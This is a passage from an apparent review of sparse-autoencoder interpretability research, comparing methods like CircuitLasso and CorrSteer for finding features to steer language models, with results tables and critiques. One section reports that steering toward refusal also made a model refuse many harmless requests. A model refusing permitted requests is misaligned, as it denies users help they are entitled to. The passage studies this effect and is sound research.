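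| Method | Mean structural error | Missed edges | False edges | Mean runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 1.90 | 0.44 | 16.3 s |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 1.65 | 0.54 | 49.1 s |
| EAP | 3.61 | 2.23 | 0.85 | 33.7 s |

On the 16 synthetic circuits, CircuitLasso was nearly as accurate as EAP-ig and took a third of the time. It made 2.3 errors per circuit, compared with 2.2 for EAP-ig and 3.1 for EAP. But the circuits have only 53 edges in total, or 3.3 each, so a method that drew no edges would make 3.3 errors per circuit. CircuitLasso missed 57% of the true edges, although about three quarters of the edges it drew were real. All seven of its false edges were in two circuits, where EAP-ig also added seven. An engineer could use the edges CircuitLasso finds as a shortlist but shouldn't conclude anything from a missing one.

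The choice of prompts probably made the task easier. Yin and colleagues pooled ordinary prompts with the corrupted ones that EAP uses for patching, and the differences between the two are designed to engage the circuit. Ordinary web text would provide less of this useful variation for the regression.

The SAE features had no known circuit for comparison. Yin and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 8,551 sentences from CoLA, a dataset in which linguists have marked sentences as acceptable or not, and averaged each feature's activity over the tokens of a sentence. They regressed each layer's features on the previous layer's features, and the linguists' labels on the last layer's features. Some of the paths make sense, such as one that runs from layer 8 to layer 12 through features for words ending in "-self".

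Other edges are spurious, such as one from a layer-11 feature for hunger and thirst to the layer-12 feature for "-self". Yin and colleagues attribute it to sentences that contain both, such as "He said that himself was hungry". The edge can't be an effect in that sentence, because "himself" comes before "hungry" and nothing computed at "hungry" can reach it. Averaging over tokens discarded the word order that would have ruled this edge out.

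The regression on the label also has problems. The label records the linguists' judgment, which may differ from the model's behavior, so a feature with an edge to the label may have none to that behavior. The features also contained little information about the label. With the best penalty, the regression classified 72.8% of new sentences correctly, compared with 69.1% when a penalty had shrunk the coefficients almost to zero. Meinshausen and Bühlmann showed that choosing the penalty by predictive accuracy, as was done here, can let in false neighbors. Still, when Yin and colleagues ablated features in GPT-2 small itself, their circuits were about as faithful as those from SHIFT, which selects features by activation patching.

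### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Yin and colleagues also compared CircuitLasso with SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. In the training set, all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so a classifier can learn gender instead of profession. In the test set, gender and profession are unrelated.

They fitted a LASSO classifier to the SAE features of one layer, ranked the features by coefficient size, and picked out the gender features by hand. They labeled features by reading the texts that activated them and editing words in a prompt to see whether they switched off. They then set the gender features to zero and either kept the classifier as it was or retrained it. Each cell below gives the accuracy on professions, then the accuracy for the worst-performing demographic group.

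| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No features removed | 61.9% / 24.4% | 69.6% / 4.1% | 70.8% / 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% / 76.0% | 72.8% / 43.7% | 77.1% / 67.9% |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5% / 75.8% | 77.5% / 50.5% | 81.5% / 69.8% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1% / 89.0% | 94.2% / 92.4% | 96.0% / 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 94.2% / 88.7% | 95.1% / 92.9% | 96.9% / 91.5% |

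CircuitLasso did about as well as SHIFT and ran seven to eight times faster, not counting the time people spent interpreting features. With retraining, its profession accuracy matched or beat that of a classifier trained on balanced data in all three models.

However, this is weak evidence about targets inside a language model, because Yin and colleagues zeroed the features in the classifier's input and did not intervene on the language model. In a linear classifier, zeroing a feature lowers the score by the feature's coefficient times its activity. The regression therefore gives the effect exactly, so the experiment does not test whether association implies influence.

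Choosing the targets also relied heavily on human judgment. Gender and profession coincide in the training set, so no statistic computed from it could separate gender features from profession features. The regression narrowed tens of thousands of features to between 41 and 59, depending on the model, a list short enough for people to read.

Yin and colleagues don't claim to have identified causal effects. They write that causal sufficiency, independent noise and linearity hold only approximately in a language model, so they don't rely on theorems that require these assumptions. They treat the regression as a low-compute approximation of the network and use its coefficients only to rank connections. They argue that the LASSO penalty makes the graph conservative because it removes weak dependencies whatever their origin, but this argument doesn't apply to the strong dependencies that a hidden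 common cause can produce.

### Groups of coactive features

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, built graphs from single prompts in Gemma 2 2B. A typical prompt gives the capitals of three countries and then continues "The capital city of China is". Their procedure was as follows:

1. In each layer, keep every SAE feature that is among the five most active at any token.
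2. Join two kept features in adjacent layers if their correlation across the tokens of the prompt is above 0.9.
3. Drop features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus.
4. Treat each connected group of the remaining features as one component.
5. Ablate each component and measure how much the probabilities of the next token change.

A correlation above 0.9 is easier to reach than it sounds, because the prompts are only about 30 tokens long. Two features that are active only on the word "China" have a correlation of exactly 1, whether or not one affects the other. The components are best understood as sets of features that respond to the same parts of a prompt.

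For most prompts, ablating two or three of the components had a much larger effect than ablating the rest, and Deng and colleagues chose among these by hand. The published feature descriptions were unreliable, and none of those for components from prompts about Spain mentioned Spain. For countries, they therefore looked at how each ablation changed the model's answer. Ablating the China component changed the most likely capital from Beijing to Madrid. For words and verbs, they merged several components that had large effects and seemed relevant.

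To steer the model, they ablated the component for a concept in the question and raised the component for another concept to a fraction of its maximum activity. When they replaced China with Nigeria in this way and asked for China's main language, the model gave "English" a probability of 71%. They counted an attempt as a success if the model's answer fitted the new concept. The questions were worded differently from the prompts they had taken the components from.

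| Task | New subject | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translations of 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Forms of 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

A new relation means, for example, asking for a country's currency and getting its capital. The average for verbs combines an 81% success rate for steering toward the first letter with 0% for steering toward a synonym, an antonym or the past tense. Most failed outputs for new verb relations were unintelligible or irrelevant to the prompt. The verb components were also less specific. Ablating them reduced accuracy on country facts from 100% to 73%, whereas ablating the country components left accuracy on verbs at 100%.

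The country results are strong and held up in Gemma 2 9B, with success rates of 93%, 97% and 92%. They are probably somewhat optimistic as estimates for new cases, because Deng and colleagues chose the steering strength that gave the highest success rate on the same questions. The strength mattered for replacing one country with another, where success was 87% at 0.05, 96% at 0.10 and only 54% at 0.20.

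It is harder to tell how much the graph contributed. The researchers got most of the same success by steering with only the feature that had the largest ablation effect for each country or relation. This worked in 83% of cases for new countries, 83% for new relations and 75% for both. The components did 10 to 15 points better, but they also contained more features. A fairer comparison would use the same number of features, chosen only for their individual ablation effects.

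### CorrSteer

In *CorrSteer* (2026), Cho, Wu and Koshiyama correlate SAE features directly with task success, without building a graph. They run a model on up to 4,000 questions, record every feature's activation while the model generates its answer, and mark each answer as right or wrong. For multi-token answers, they use each feature's maximum activation. They choose the features that correlate most positively with success. To steer, they add each chosen feature's decoder direction at every generated token, scaled by the feature's average activation on correct answers.

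The method has three versions. CorrSteer-S uses the single most correlated feature in the whole model, and CorrSteer-A uses the most correlated feature in each layer. CorrSteer-P starts with CorrSteer-A's features, steers with each one alone on a validation set, and keeps only those that improve on the unsteered model. The table shows results for Gemma-2 2B, with standard deviations over repeated runs.

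| Benchmark | Unsteered | CorrSteer-S | CorrSteer-A | CorrSteer-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 52.2% | 53.0% | 55.5 ± 0.6% | 54.7 ± 1.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous (social bias) | 59.5% | 62.4% | 62.1 ± 0.8% | 66.0 ± 2.2% |
| HarmBench (refusals of harmful requests) | 46.6% | 46.6% | 73.8 ± 8.8% | 66.1 ± 20.2% |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 54.4% | 53.6% | 40.3 ± 24.4% | 53.1 ± 0.7% |

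Cho and colleagues describe correlation as a way to select candidates and intervention as the causal test. But the gains they emphasize, 3.3 points on MMLU and 27.1 on HarmBench, come from CorrSteer-A, which doesn't test candidates individually. Those gains are better evidence for correlation as a selection rule because no experiment had removed the bad candidates. Skipping that step is risky, as the GSM8K results show. CorrSteer-A lost 14 points on average and varied enormously between runs, while the pruned version lost just over one point. Cho and colleagues suggest that multi-step reasoning needs different steering at different steps, whereas CorrSteer adds the same directions throughout.

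The MMLU gain is real but may have little to do with knowledge. Unsteered Gemma often answers the four-option questions with something other than A, B, C or D. Cho and colleagues found that forcing it to choose one of those letters without steering gave 55.4%, almost exactly the average for CorrSteer-A. In the one run where they compare the two, steering scored 0.9 points higher. They also removed the 11 selected features whose descriptions concerned code, punctuation or formatting. The other 14 still gave 55.1%, which they take as evidence that the gain isn't just due to format. But a feature with a medical description could also make the model more likely to answer with a letter.

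As a control, they replaced the picks with randomly chosen features, one per layer. Accuracy fell to 6.3%, or 28.7% when they forced the model to choose a letter, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Correlation clearly selected better features than chance. The control is weaker evidence that the picks were especially good, because random steering damaged the model so much that almost any harmless feature would have done better. Selection by mutual information, which can detect nonlinear associations, is a more informative comparison. It reached 55.0% on MMLU, which differs from the correlation result by no more than the variation between runs. Fine-tuning reached 55.8% but had more side effects than CorrSteer-A. Of the answers that changed, 41% changed for the worse after fine-tuning, compared with 21% under CorrSteer-A.

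Another result is a reason not to read the correlations as effects. When Cho and colleagues subtracted the feature most negatively correlated with correct answers in each layer, accuracy on the unambiguous BBQ questions fell from 75.4% to 12.2%. If those features had been causing wrong answers, accuracy should have risen.

### Steering toward refusal

On HarmBench, the best feature in every layer had a correlation with refusal of between 0.69 and 0.78, even in layer 1, where the chosen feature responds to semicolons. The correlations are probably high in every layer because Cho and colleagues recorded the features while the model was writing its reply, and the text of the reply determines whether it is a refusal. Once a model has written "I cannot", that text activates features for the first person and for denial at later tokens. Part of the correlation therefore comes from the behavior affecting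 the features, even though the model computes the features before the output at each token.

The chosen targets worked anyway, perhaps because pushing a model toward the typical wording of refusals makes it refuse. Steering on them also made the model refuse harmless requests. In one run, Cho and colleagues varied the steering strength and measured refusals on HarmBench and on the safe prompts of XSTest, which resemble harmful ones.

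| Strength, relative to normal | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 21.9% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% |

At normal strength, refusals of harmful requests rose by 14 points and refusals of safe ones by almost 20. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the method avoids excessive refusal. At double strength, the model broke down.

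In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested CorrSteer-A on Qwen3.5-4B-Base with harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks. CorrSteer-A reduced harmful responses from 90.3% to 43.7%, while steering with random SAE features left them at 90.4%. But only 23.7% of the responses under CorrSteer-A were coherent refusals, and 20.3% were degenerate text. Ding and colleagues point out that CorrSteer needs examples in which the unsteered model already refuses, and this model refused only 3.7% of the time. They were proposing a rival method and had to adapt CorrSteer to their setting, so the comparison may not show CorrSteer at its best. Still, the result supports the view that selecting features by their correlation with success works only if the recordings contain enough successes.

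### How many picks survive a test

CorrSteer-P tests each target on an observational shortlist individually, which gives a rare measure of the shortlist's quality. In Llama-3.1 8B, results from the same selection rule varied widely across benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Picks that passed | Unsteered | All picks | Passing picks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 27 of 31 | 0.7% | 17.9% | 15.7% |
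| MMLU | 24 of 31 | 61.4% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| BBQ, unambiguous | 17 of 31 | 90.1% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 14 of 31 | 84.0% | 86.8% | 87.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 5 of 31 | 32.1% | 34.7% | 35.1% |

On MMLU, 77% of the features picked by the ranking passed the validation test, but only 16% passed on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten options per question. These figures need caution because a feature passes if it improves validation accuracy by any amount, so one that changed a few answers at random would pass a little less than half the time. The two BBQ results are close to that level. For HarmBench, the validation set had only about 12 prompts. The most correlated feature, tested alone on the full test set, reduced refusals from 0.7% to 0.4%.

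The share of picks that pass also doesn't predict the gain. On MMLU, 24 features passed and together added 0.3 points. On MMLU-Pro, only five passed, but together they added 3.0 points, slightly more than all 31 picks did.

As discussed earlier, testing picks one at a time can reject features that help only in combination. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) describes an experiment that could detect such features by steering Llama-3.1 8B with combinations of the 16 MMLU-Pro picks that had the largest correlations. Only five picks passed in CorrSteer-P, so at least 11 of those 16 failed when tested alone.

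Screening quality also varied in work by Khan and colleagues. They shortlisted 300 features by activity in each condition, and between 75 and all 300 of these had a measurable effect on the model's output, depending on the model and layer.

Rankings seem to be more useful for finding candidate features than for ordering them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) tested four statistical scores for choosing features to steer with, though not CorrSteer's. It compared the top 100 features with sets that combined the top 50 and a random 50 from the next 100. Over 32 random draws, some of the mixed sets steered better than the top 100. Some of the useful low-ranked features had decoder directions similar to those of features near the top, probably because the SAE had split one concept between them. Adding such neighbors to the selection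 usually improved steering by a point or two, and in one case by 4.5.

### What the three methods have in common

CircuitLasso is the only one of the three that measures association conditionally. The coactivation method and CorrSteer use plain correlation, but they provide better evidence about steering because their experiments changed the model's own activations and measured its output. None of the studies compared a shortlist from conditional associations with an equally long one from plain correlations. Their success therefore supports using observational data to find candidates, but doesn't show that controlling for other features finds better ones.

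All three methods use layer order to some extent. CircuitLasso and the coactivation method draw edges only from earlier layers to later ones, which rules out reversed edges. CorrSteer draws no edges between features, but it selects one feature from each layer and measures success by the final answer. The features therefore come before the answer, though this order no longer holds when the answer is long.

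The tasks are also narrow. The best results involve ten countries, a fixed list of professions or a choice between a few letters. Researchers can score thousands of such answers automatically, and a steering direction has to influence only one or a few tokens. The worst result came from GSM8K, where the model writes out its reasoning and an early disturbance can disrupt every later step.

In most cases, researchers ran some experiment before making the final choice of features. Deng and colleagues ablated every component before choosing any, and CorrSteer-P tests every feature it picks. For Bias in Bios, Yin and colleagues edited words in prompts, which tests what activates a feature but not what the feature does. CorrSteer-A comes closest to relying on observational data alone, and its correlations were of little use in predicting when it would fail. In Gemma-2 2B, the strongest feature's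 correlation with success was 0.40 on MMLU, where steering raised the score by three points, and 0.35 on GSM8K, where steering lowered it by fourteen.

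## Features that track a concept but do not control it

A feature can track a concept almost perfectly without influencing how the model responds to it. When a question concerns something that doesn't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia", the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B invents an answer about 70% of the time. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's activations still distinguish fake names from real ones. From layer 5 onward, a linear classifier separated the two without error, and one SAE feature was active on 88% of the fake names and none of the real ones. But amplifying that feature up to 50-fold didn't make the model refuse more often, and ablating the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best separated the two groups had no effect. Steering along the average difference between fake and real names made the model refuse less often.

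Adding refusals to a dependence graph would not necessarily reveal the problem. Suppose that half the questions use fake names, that the model refuses 30% of those and none of the real ones, and that the feature is active on 88% of the fake ones whether or not the model refuses. The feature and refusal then have a correlation of 0.37, although neither affects the other. Causal sufficiency fails because the graph omits their common cause, which is whether the name is fake. A graph that included it would have no line between the feature and refusal. Galeone and colleagues knew which names were fake because they had made them up, but an engineer working with ordinary text would not have that label.

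A direction that tracks a concept can also control it. The same model normally wraps JSON output in code fences. Galeone and colleagues used the model's output weights to compute a single direction that distinguished fenced from unfenced answers and, when added, removed the fences from every test answer. The angle between the direction that detects a behavior and the direction that produces it was not a useful predictor of such cases, though they had hoped it would be. The detection and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular in all four models they tested, including a Llama model that refused every fake question. Most of their experiments used only 20 to 55 questions per condition.

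### Input and output scores

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which respond to particular tokens in the text, from output features, which change the tokens the model writes. They scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B on both properties.

Both scores use a list of the 20 tokens that score highest when the model's output weights are applied to the feature's decoder direction. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list, so once the list is made, computing the score requires only recorded activations.

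The output score needs an intervention. Arad and colleagues ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature by ten times the activity of the most active feature. They then took the listed token that ranked highest among the model's predictions and computed

P = (1 − r/V) p

where p is the token's probability, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. Since V is very large, the score is nearly the same as the rise in probability.

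Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. The reverse was true in the last third, and both scores were low in between. A layer-8 feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, while a layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with the "hair" feature at a suitable strength turned "She saw a" into a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

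The feature for "primary" did affect the output at high strength, but the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". The few features that scored high on both measures often behaved similarly. Raising one for "contact" produced text full of "lenses". Even an accurate label of what activates such a feature can therefore be a bad prediction of what steering will do.

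Whether a dependence graph would reveal this mistake depends on how the engineer defines the behavior R. If R is the probability that the next token is "primary", the feature should show little dependence on R because a word rarely follows itself, so the engineer could drop the feature without a test. If R instead counts mentions of "primary" anywhere in a generated text, the feature will correlate strongly with R because those mentions activate it. An edge between them is therefore not evidence that the feature affects R. CorrSteer's recordings during generation have the same problem.

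### How much filtering by output score helps

Arad and colleagues then steered each feature on 50 neutral prompts and counted how many tokens from its list appeared in each short continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6, and it rose to between 1.1 and 1.4 after they dropped features with an output score below 0.9. A threshold of only 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by about 0.4, while removing random features made no significant difference. The test is somewhat circular because the output score and the count use the same token list, but it shows that a one-token experiment predicts the result of a longer one.

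AxBench, a public benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test. It pairs each concept with an SAE feature, and a language model rates how well the steered text expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how relevant it is to the instruction. The table shows scores out of 2 for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
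| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report that their filtered features improved two- to threefold on AxBench's published scores. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the gain was 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. Filtering out a feature also drops its concept from the average, so part of the gain may come from leaving out concepts that are hard to steer. Prompting still did about twice as well as the filtered features.

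The gain supports testing features by intervention, since that is how the output score is measured. The time required also weakens the argument that such tests take too much computation. Scoring took six seconds per feature on one GPU, so scoring all 131,072 features of a large SAE would take about nine days, or less than a day on ten GPUs. A shortlist from a dependence graph is more useful when each test needs many prompts or long generated answers.

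Restricting the choice to later layers achieved some of the gain without any intervention, raising the average count from 0.5–0.6 to about 0.8. However, the best layer for changing a concept can differ from the best layer for reading it. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that, in models that handle several kinds of input, steering typically worked best before the layer where a linear classifier read the information most accurately. Picking the SAE whose features are easiest to interpret does not help either. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), an SAE's interpretability score had a rank correlation of only −0.07 with how much feature selection improved its steering.

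### Concepts that separate in recordings but not under steering

Even a feature with a clear effect on its own concept may change others that it never tracked. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this with 382,884 sentences generated from a grammar. Each sentence has labels for four concepts:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
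- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

The sentence "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", for example, is labeled as active, present tense, positive and about science. Mueller and colleagues varied how strongly two of the labels were correlated, such as science and positive sentiment. For each level of correlation, they trained several types of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, leaving the language models unchanged.

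The features looked well separated in the recordings. When Mueller and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the concepts from all the features together, most features were useful for only one concept. But each concept was spread over several features, and for most of the SAEs, classifiers kept improving as they were allowed more features, up to about ten.

For steering, Mueller and colleagues chose features by gradient instead of correlation, citing the finding that input and output features differ. For each concept value, they took the feature with the largest estimated effect on a classifier at the model's last layer. They set that feature to five times its maximum recorded activity and measured how the predictions for all the concepts changed. Selectivity is the size of the change in the intended value divided by the total size of the changes in the other three concepts' values. The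 table gives averages for a weak (0.1) and a strong (0.9) correlation in the SAE's training sentences.

| Type of SAE | Pythia-70M, 0.1 | Pythia-70M, 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Sparse shift (trained on differences between activations) | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. Since the other three concepts have seven to nine values in total, the average side effect is about half the size of the intended one. Some features were much more selective, and the best reached 2.74. Stronger correlation between concepts in the training sentences did not consistently reduce selectivity, so the side effects can't be mainly due to the SAEs learning correlated concepts as one.

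This result contradicts the premise that concepts can be manipulated separately, and a graph with output nodes would probably not have shown it. The classifiers that predicted concepts from all the features together are close to what such a graph contains, and they linked most features to one concept. Replacing the sentence labels with the last-layer predictions would have made little difference, because the two nearly always agree on ordinary sentences. The side effects appeared only under steering, and the strength of the edit may explain some of them, since five times the maximum is far outside the recorded range.

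Mueller and colleagues chose features by gradient, so a mistaken choice of input features can't explain the poor selectivity, and the study doesn't measure how well features chosen by correlation would have done.

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. The sum of the separate effects predicted the joint effect on a concept's log-odds with an R² between 0.93 and 1. They take this as evidence that the features act on separate subspaces. But even when effects are additive, a feature can still affect another feature's concept. For example, if a science feature raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 1 and a sentiment feature raises them by 3, steering both raises them by 4. An engineer who steers the science feature to get only more science would also get more positive text.

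Additivity was almost guaranteed for the sparse shift SAEs because they operate on the last layer, where the linear classifiers are also applied. Additivity in the other SAEs is more informative, but it was shown only for classifier predictions on simple generated sentences. In generated text, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen saw damage from three features together that was barely present with any one alone.

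### Matched directions that never activate

In a small artificial network, a researcher can know exactly which concepts the network represents and in which directions. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a network to compress 32 synthetic features into eight dimensions, and the network kept 22 of the features. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 units each on the network's activations and matched each kept feature to the unit with the most similar decoder direction. In a deliberately weak SAE, 17 of the 22 matched units never activated in 500 samples that contained only their feature, so ablating them had no effect. In a better SAE, only two of the 22 matched units never activated.

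Only one of the 17 units met a standard threshold for recovery, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, so most were poor matches. The abstract incorrectly describes the 17 as 77% of the features that met this threshold. In a later run with tighter control of randomness, three of 18 well-matched features were inert in the weak SAE and two of 22 in the better one.

These five failures had cosine similarities of 0.986 or more. In each case, the network had stored two features in opposite directions along one axis, and the SAE had learned a single unit for the axis. A unit's activity can't be negative, so the unit was active for one feature and never for the other. When Bal forced the unit to a negative value, the second feature's output rose by 143 to 310 times the average change in the other outputs. The unit therefore worked very well for steering the second feature, even though it was useless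 for detecting or ablating it.

Cosine similarity between directions does not measure dependence between activities, so the audit is not direct evidence against dependence graphs. A graph with nodes for the network's outputs would probably have ruled out the units that never activated with their features. But it could have led an engineer to overlook the five that worked for steering, because rare features that are never active together have correlations near zero (here about −0.05). The steering effect also depended on negative activities, which no recording contains, so the assumption of a stable effect also fails.

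The numbers come from a tiny network, and the later run trained each SAE only once. Bal also checked 83 concepts against one layer of a public SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven passed, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of those never activated, so the sample is too small to estimate a rate.

### Name features in GPT-2 small

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an SAE with 1,024 features on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, using 2,000 prompts with 16 names. The task was the same as in the research on backup heads, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Each name had at least one feature that was strongly active when the name was the right answer (average activity of 30 to 52) and nearly inactive when it was the repeated name (0 to 7). Each of the ten most selective features also perfectly distinguished prompts where its name was the answer from prompts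 without that name.

Ablating one of these features reduced the margin between the right and wrong names by an average of 0.67 on prompts where its name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. This effect is far smaller than the association between the features and the margin would suggest. On average, the score for "Mary" is about 3.7 higher than the other name's when Mary is the answer and 3.7 lower when Mary is the repeated name. The feature for Mary is strongly active in the first case and nearly inactive in the second. If the feature caused this whole difference, ablating it would reduce the margin by about 7.4, but the measured reduction was 0.97.

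The assumption of causal sufficiency fails again, because the prompt determines both the feature and everything else that promotes the right name. A graph with a node for the margin would have pointed to a feature that does have an effect, but a regression without enough controls would have given a coefficient about eight times too large.

Munigety also ablated fifteen selective features together. The average margin fell from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still got 98.4% of prompts right. Munigety concludes that the features contribute but are not necessary, because the network has redundant pathways. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it sounds, because each feature served one name, so usually only one or two of the fifteen were relevant to a given prompt. A typical loss of 0.7 is too small to overturn a margin of 3.7. Accuracy was already 98.4% after the first ablation and stayed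 the same as more features were ablated.

Among the ten most selective features, the more selective ones tended to have smaller effects (correlation −0.56). But with only ten features, the 95% interval runs from about −0.88 to 0.11, and the least selective of the ten also had one of the smallest effects. It is safer to conclude that selectivity was no use for ranking these features by effect size.

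Munigety also rephrased the prompts to end with phrases like "it was John who handed a drink to". The features still detected their names perfectly, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42, and the effect for the name Sid fell from 0.85 to 0.08. These drops contradict the premise that a feature's effect is stable across wordings. Estimating a new graph from the rephrased prompts would probably not have revealed the change, because each feature was still active when its name was the answer.

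### Weak effects and spread-out representations

A feature may have a weak effect because the network spreads its concept over many features. Removing any one of them then does little, even though the concept as a whole drives the behavior. Several of these studies contain evidence of such spreading. Mueller and colleagues needed about ten features to read a single concept well. In Bal's first experiment, SAEs with the weak configuration reconstructed the network's activations more accurately than those with the better one, so information about the features with inert matches was probably present in other units. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding a single direction reliably changed the language in which models wrote, but removing it did not fully erase the language. Liu and colleagues found useful features that ranked low, which also suggests spreading.

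The reply is a good reason not to conclude from one weak ablation that a concept is irrelevant, or that the graph pointed to the wrong part of the network. But the single feature is still no better a target, because ablating it alone has little effect.

Ablating a group of features for the same concept can distinguish spreading from irrelevance. If the concept is spread out, the effect should grow with the size of the group and exceed the effect of ablating equally large groups of unrelated features. Ablating every feature for one name would test this, but Munigety's fifteen features belonged to different names. The group may also need to include backup components. Deng and colleagues came closer by comparing coactive groups with single features, but they had no unrelated groups of the same size as a control.

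In the Norlandia case, it is still unclear whether the model uses the distinction between fake and real names to predict the next token. Removing a direction that distinguished them left the prediction essentially unchanged, which suggests that the model does not use that direction. But Galeone and colleagues also found a second direction, nearly perpendicular to the first, that distinguished the names equally well. Removing one direction leaves the other in place, so the model may still use the distinction.

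Spreading also makes a dependence graph harder to use, for the same reason near-duplicate features do, and the solution is again to group the features before estimating the graph.

### Recordings labeled by the output

Recordings can predict control quite well when the labels describe what the model answers. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, studied six models with 38 sets of multiple-choice questions, each with a desired and an undesired answer. They recorded activations for both answers and used the difference between the two averages as the steering vector. They then measured separation as

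‖μ‖² / (total variance for desired answers + total variance for undesired answers)

where μ is the steering vector. Steerability was the rate at which the model's preference for the desired answer rose with steering strength on new questions.

Separation and steerability had a correlation of 0.76, and it was still 0.74 after Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for either the dataset or the layer. The length of the steering vector can't fully explain this correlation, even though a longer vector would raise both quantities. Steerability also correlated, at between 0.63 and 0.82 in each model, with a measure that ignores length and depends only on how consistently the individual pairs differ in the direction of μ.

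These recordings differ from the earlier ones in two ways. The two groups contain the same questions and differ only in the answer, so the contrast can't come from the topic of the question. The steering vector also uses the whole activation vector, so it can act on a concept that an SAE would split among many features. The study did not separate the effects of these two differences, and it did not test single SAE features or generated text. Still, an engineer who wants a shortlist of targets from recordings would do better to compare different answers to the same prompts than to compare prompts on different topics.

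## What an intervention must show to validate a target

A test can look like an intervention without changing anything in the model. Meherab and colleagues report that their Causal Concept Graphs identify influential features in GPT-2 Medium, with a fidelity score of 5.65 against 1.03 for random choice. But the formula for this score uses only the recorded activations and the fitted graph.

### A score computed inside the graph

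Meherab and colleagues averaged the layer-12 residual stream over the tokens of each prompt and trained a small SAE on the averages. They kept the 64 most frequently active features in a table C, with one row per prompt and one column per feature. They fit a weight matrix W that predicts each feature from the others, so that C ≈ CW, with penalties that favor few arrows and no cycles.

To "ablate" feature i, they set its column in C to zero and recorded how much the predictions CW changed for the features that i points to. The prediction for feature j is a sum of terms c_k W_kj, so removing feature i changes it by exactly c_i W_ij. The measured effect is therefore

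Δ_i = (total activity of i) × (average weight of i's arrows)

Both factors are known before the ablation. GPT-2 never runs with the feature removed, so the score assumes that the arrows in this single-layer graph are real effects.

The score compares the 20 features that have the most outgoing arrows with 20 random ones. It is the average over the pairs of

min(Δ_target / max(Δ_random, 0.001), 10)

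A random feature with no outgoing arrows has Δ = 0, which gives its pair the maximum score of 10. Meherab and colleagues write that this happened often. If it happened in half the pairs, the chosen features would need to do only 1.3 times as well as the random ones in the other half to reach an average of 5.65.

The random baseline is hard to reconcile with this. If a quarter of the features had no outgoing arrows, many pairs of random features would also score 10, so comparing random features with each other should give at least 2.4. Yet the paper reports 1.032 for random choice, with the same spread, on all three of its datasets.

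Ranking features by variance scored 3.38, and ranking them by activation magnitude scored 2.48. The formula used to score both these methods and the graph relies on the graph's own weights, so the comparison depended on those weights. The scoring also reused the 300 prompts per dataset used to fit the graph.

Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that their model is linear, covers one layer of one network, and was compared with simplified baselines. They advise treating the graphs as partial evidence. A real test would require ablating each of the 64 features in GPT-2 itself on all 300 prompts. That takes 19,200 runs per dataset, which is little compute for a model with 355 million parameters.

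### A test that can fail

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, provides a better example to follow, although the targets were whole steering vectors and not features from a graph. Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviors, including sycophancy and refusal. Raj used one set of questions to build the steering vectors and a second set to choose the layer, after a search that included nine layers at nine strengths. Raj then chose the strength that changed the behavior most without lowering the score on any of three general benchmarks by more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Finally, Raj tested these choices on new questions and did not revise them when they failed.

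A similar test for targets from a dependence graph could have these steps:

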